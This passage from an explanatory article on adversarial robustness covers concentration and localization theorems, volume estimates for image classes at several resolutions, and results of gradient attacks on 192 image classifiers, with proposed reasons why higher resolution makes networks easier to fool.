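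Shafahi and colleagues' unit-cube theorem gives a similar conclusion without that assumption. If a label fills at most half of the cube, a class with 99% robust accuracy at b = 2 must have 99% of its probability in less than 3 ten-millionths of the cube's volume.

For Hamming distance, the 2024 paper proves a bound of exp(−b²/n) divided by the volume of the region outside A. The bound is weak unless b is larger than √n. The paper infers that ImageNet is localized because people can still recognize an image after a few pixels have changed. But for ten changes among 150,528 pixel values, exp(−b²/n) is 0.9993, so the bound hardly restricts the volume.

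### When localization is enough

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal, Sulam and Vidal therefore define strongly localized distributions, in which the classes must also be separated. Each class k must have a region Q_k that contains at least 1 − θ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2b of any other class's region. They prove that some classifier then has an error of at most θ + γ under attack.

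The classifier gives label k to every point that is within b of Q_k but not within b of any other region. Suppose x lies in Q_k and is more than 2b from the other regions. A perturbation of length at most b moves x to a point that is still within b of Q_k and more than b from the others, so the classifier still gives it label k.

This proof does not use the volumes of the regions. The separation between regions makes the classifier robust, and in high dimensions it also forces the regions to be small. By the isoperimetric argument for the unit cube, two regions of equal volume that are a distance of 4 apart can each fill at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube.

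The theorem does not show how to find the regions from training data. Pal, Vidal and Sulam approached this problem with a classifier whose decision regions are unions of boxes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it improved on earlier certified defences against attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount.

### How localization empties the unit-cube bound

The failure term in the unit-cube theorem contains the factor U · exp(−πb²), where U is the class's highest density. If the class has nearly all its probability in a volume of exp(−a·n), U must be at least about exp(a·n), so the bound gives no information until b is about √(a·n/π).

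Once a exceeds π/6 (about 0.52), that length is greater than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, so the theorem implies nothing about small perturbations.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that localization invalidates the assumptions of concentration-based impossibility results in general. This is true of the unit-cube theorem, which depends on density, but the error-region theorems depend only on how sets expand under the data distribution. The dark images show that a localized class can still satisfy the assumptions of the error-region theorems.

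### Measuring volume at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localization changes with resolution by shrinking the same images to several sizes. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

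To estimate a class's volume, they enclosed all its images in a box whose sides are aligned with the class's principal components. The localization rate is −ln(volume)/n. The table gives their estimates.

| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

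Every rate is well above 0.52, so the unit-cube theorem gives no useful bound for these classes. The rates also rise with resolution, which means volume shrinks faster than exponentially in n. Much of this localization is common to all images in a dataset, since the box around a whole dataset is also extremely small.

The main difficulty is having too few images. A 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 values, but a VegSeed class has only 300 images. A box fitted to fewer images than dimensions has some sides of length zero, and so no volume. The team therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device rather than an attempt to sample the true class distribution.

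Even with 30,000 independent images, the rate would appear to rise, because the box is too thin in some directions when the number of samples is close to n. This adds about 0.03 to the rate at 32 by 32 and 0.39 at 96 by 96, by a rough calculation for Gaussian data. The measured increases are between 1.4 and 2.1, so this effect alone cannot explain them. But a hundred versions of one photograph are far from independent, so the real error could be larger.

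A higher localization rate may also reflect redundancy between pixels. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, which makes a class thinner in many directions. If pixels are exact duplicates, the class has zero volume, but the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image stays the same. The localization rate is therefore a poor measure of how robust a classifier could be.

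Research on density models suggests another reason a single number may describe an image dataset poorly. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the ImageNet images with the highest estimated probability typically show one object on a plain background, and those with the lowest are densely textured. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) also describes a broad spread of likelihoods in ImageNet. Since U depends only on the highest density, a few very plain images could make it enormous even if the textured ones were much more spread out.

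There is less comparable evidence for text. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) examines concentration among the vectors that represent texts in language models, but for document retrieval rather than adversarial examples.

### Attacks on 192 networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained networks on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP. Each architecture came in four versions: an ordinary one, one with adversarial training (training on attacked images), one that compresses its inputs as JPEGs and one that removes noise from its inputs. With three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks.

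The attack was projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit too large to constrain it. It stopped as soon as the label changed, and the team tuned the step size to keep the perturbation small. They measured distortion by mean squared error (MSE), the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by n. For each network, they recorded the MSE at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network originally classified correctly.

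An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker has chosen. The table gives results for the most robust network in each case, with targeted results averaged over the possible target labels. The Euclidean lengths are calculated from the MSE values.

| Dataset | Pixels per side | Untargeted MSE (millionths) | Untargeted Euclidean length | Targeted MSE (millionths) |
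|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 667 | 2.9 | 2,550 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 97.1 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 315 | 2.0 | 1,120 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 56.6 | 5.2 | 149 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 71.1 | 0.9 | 246 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | 3.28 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

From the lowest to the highest resolution, the untargeted MSE fell by a factor of about 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. For ResynthDB at 400 pixels per side, the typical change to a pixel value was less than half a brightness level on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

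The Euclidean length of the perturbation increased in all three cases. Attacks became easier only relative to the size of the image, whose Euclidean norm grows about sixfold between these resolutions. If the required length had stayed constant, as the unit-cube theorem predicts for spread-out classes, the MSE would have fallen by a factor of 39. If the larger images had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the MSE needed to fool the best possible classifier would not have changed. The measured decreases in MSE lie between these two outcomes.

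Targeted attacks required two to four times the MSE of untargeted ones. The team also extended the unit-cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every label fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, choosing the label adds at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the length in their bound. For V₀ = 1/30, this addition is 1.04 in any dimension, so it becomes negligible relative to the total length as images get larger. But the extended theorem contains the same constant U, so it gives no information about these images either.

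The measurements agree only partly with that prediction. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE fell from 3.8 to 2.2 for VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 for Food-30, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for ResynthDB. The gap in Euclidean length narrowed only for VegSeed.

### How both findings can be true

As resolution rose, the classes became more localized, but the networks became easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

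The dark and bright images show how both findings can occur together. A classifier that uses only the first pixel value, and outputs "bright" if it exceeds 0.5, makes no errors on either class. But an attacker can change its output for any dark image by raising that value, by 0.3 on average. The length of this perturbation does not depend on n, so its MSE falls in proportion to 1/n. This weakness comes entirely from a poor choice of classifier, since the classes are localized and well separated, and the classifier that averages all the values becomes harder to fool as n grows.

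Training could produce a similar weakness. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study data that vary in only d of their n dimensions. Their estimates of d range from 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Within each cluster of training data, a network's weights in the other directions do almost nothing except shift the output by a constant. An attacker can change the output by moving the input in those directions, without making the image look like another class.

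Haldar and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as the gap n − d grows. They predict that unnecessarily high resolution makes networks more vulnerable. This would explain the 2026 results, because training leaves the network poorly controlled in the directions in which a class is thin. But their proof assumes well-separated clusters and converged training, and it does not cover the deeper networks in the 2026 experiments.

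Shafahi and colleagues had seen a similar effect on MNIST images enlarged by duplicating pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarial training removed this effect of resolution, and the perturbation the networks could withstand roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

Adversarial training did not remove it in 2026, but the training attack may have been too weak for large images. The attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as is common for this attack, it moved the training images a distance of at most 2 at every resolution, which is a much smaller relative change for an image with 480,000 values than for one with 12,288.

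Network design is another possible cause. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the ℓ1 norm of a network's gradient grows like √n for many standard architectures. With a larger gradient, a small change to every pixel affects the output more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the CLIP-based networks resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels, yet the MSE needed to fool the ordinary one on VegSeed still fell tenfold as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side.

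*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the regions that networks assign to each label, rather than the images that belong to each class. Across many RobustBench models, the squared distance from a random image to such a region was about 600 when the region had few dimensions and approached zero as the number of dimensions rose. A natural class can therefore be highly localized while a network gives its label to a much larger part of the space.

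### Why successful attacks do not confirm concentration

A successful attack shows only that one classifier has errors near the tested images, whereas concentration is a property of every set of a given probability. Attacks on CIFAR-10 networks regularly succeed, even though the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found for that dataset hardly expands.

Practical attacks can also cause errors that the concentration theorems do not cover. The one-pixel classifier makes no errors on unaltered images, so the error-region theorems do not apply to it, but an attacker can fool it on every image. The altered images have probability zero under the original distribution. If attacks on photographs mostly rely on such images, their success depends on how networks behave on unnatural images rather than on how natural images are distributed.

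The efficient-attack theorems require more than concentration. Both MUCIO and the transport attack of Beigi and colleagues assume independent coordinates, and the coordinates of photographs are not independent at any resolution. A reduction could extend either attack to photographs, but only if it used efficient maps between photographs and one of the distributions that the theorems cover.

Projected gradient descent does not need such maps, and it succeeded against all the networks in the 2026 study. Attackers who cannot see the gradients can use HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's answers and which Pal, Sulam and Vidal used against their own classifier. A defender therefore gains no protection from photographs falling outside the efficient-attack theorems. Even a proof that image classes are strongly localized would show only that a robust classifier exists, and the defender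 would still have to find it.
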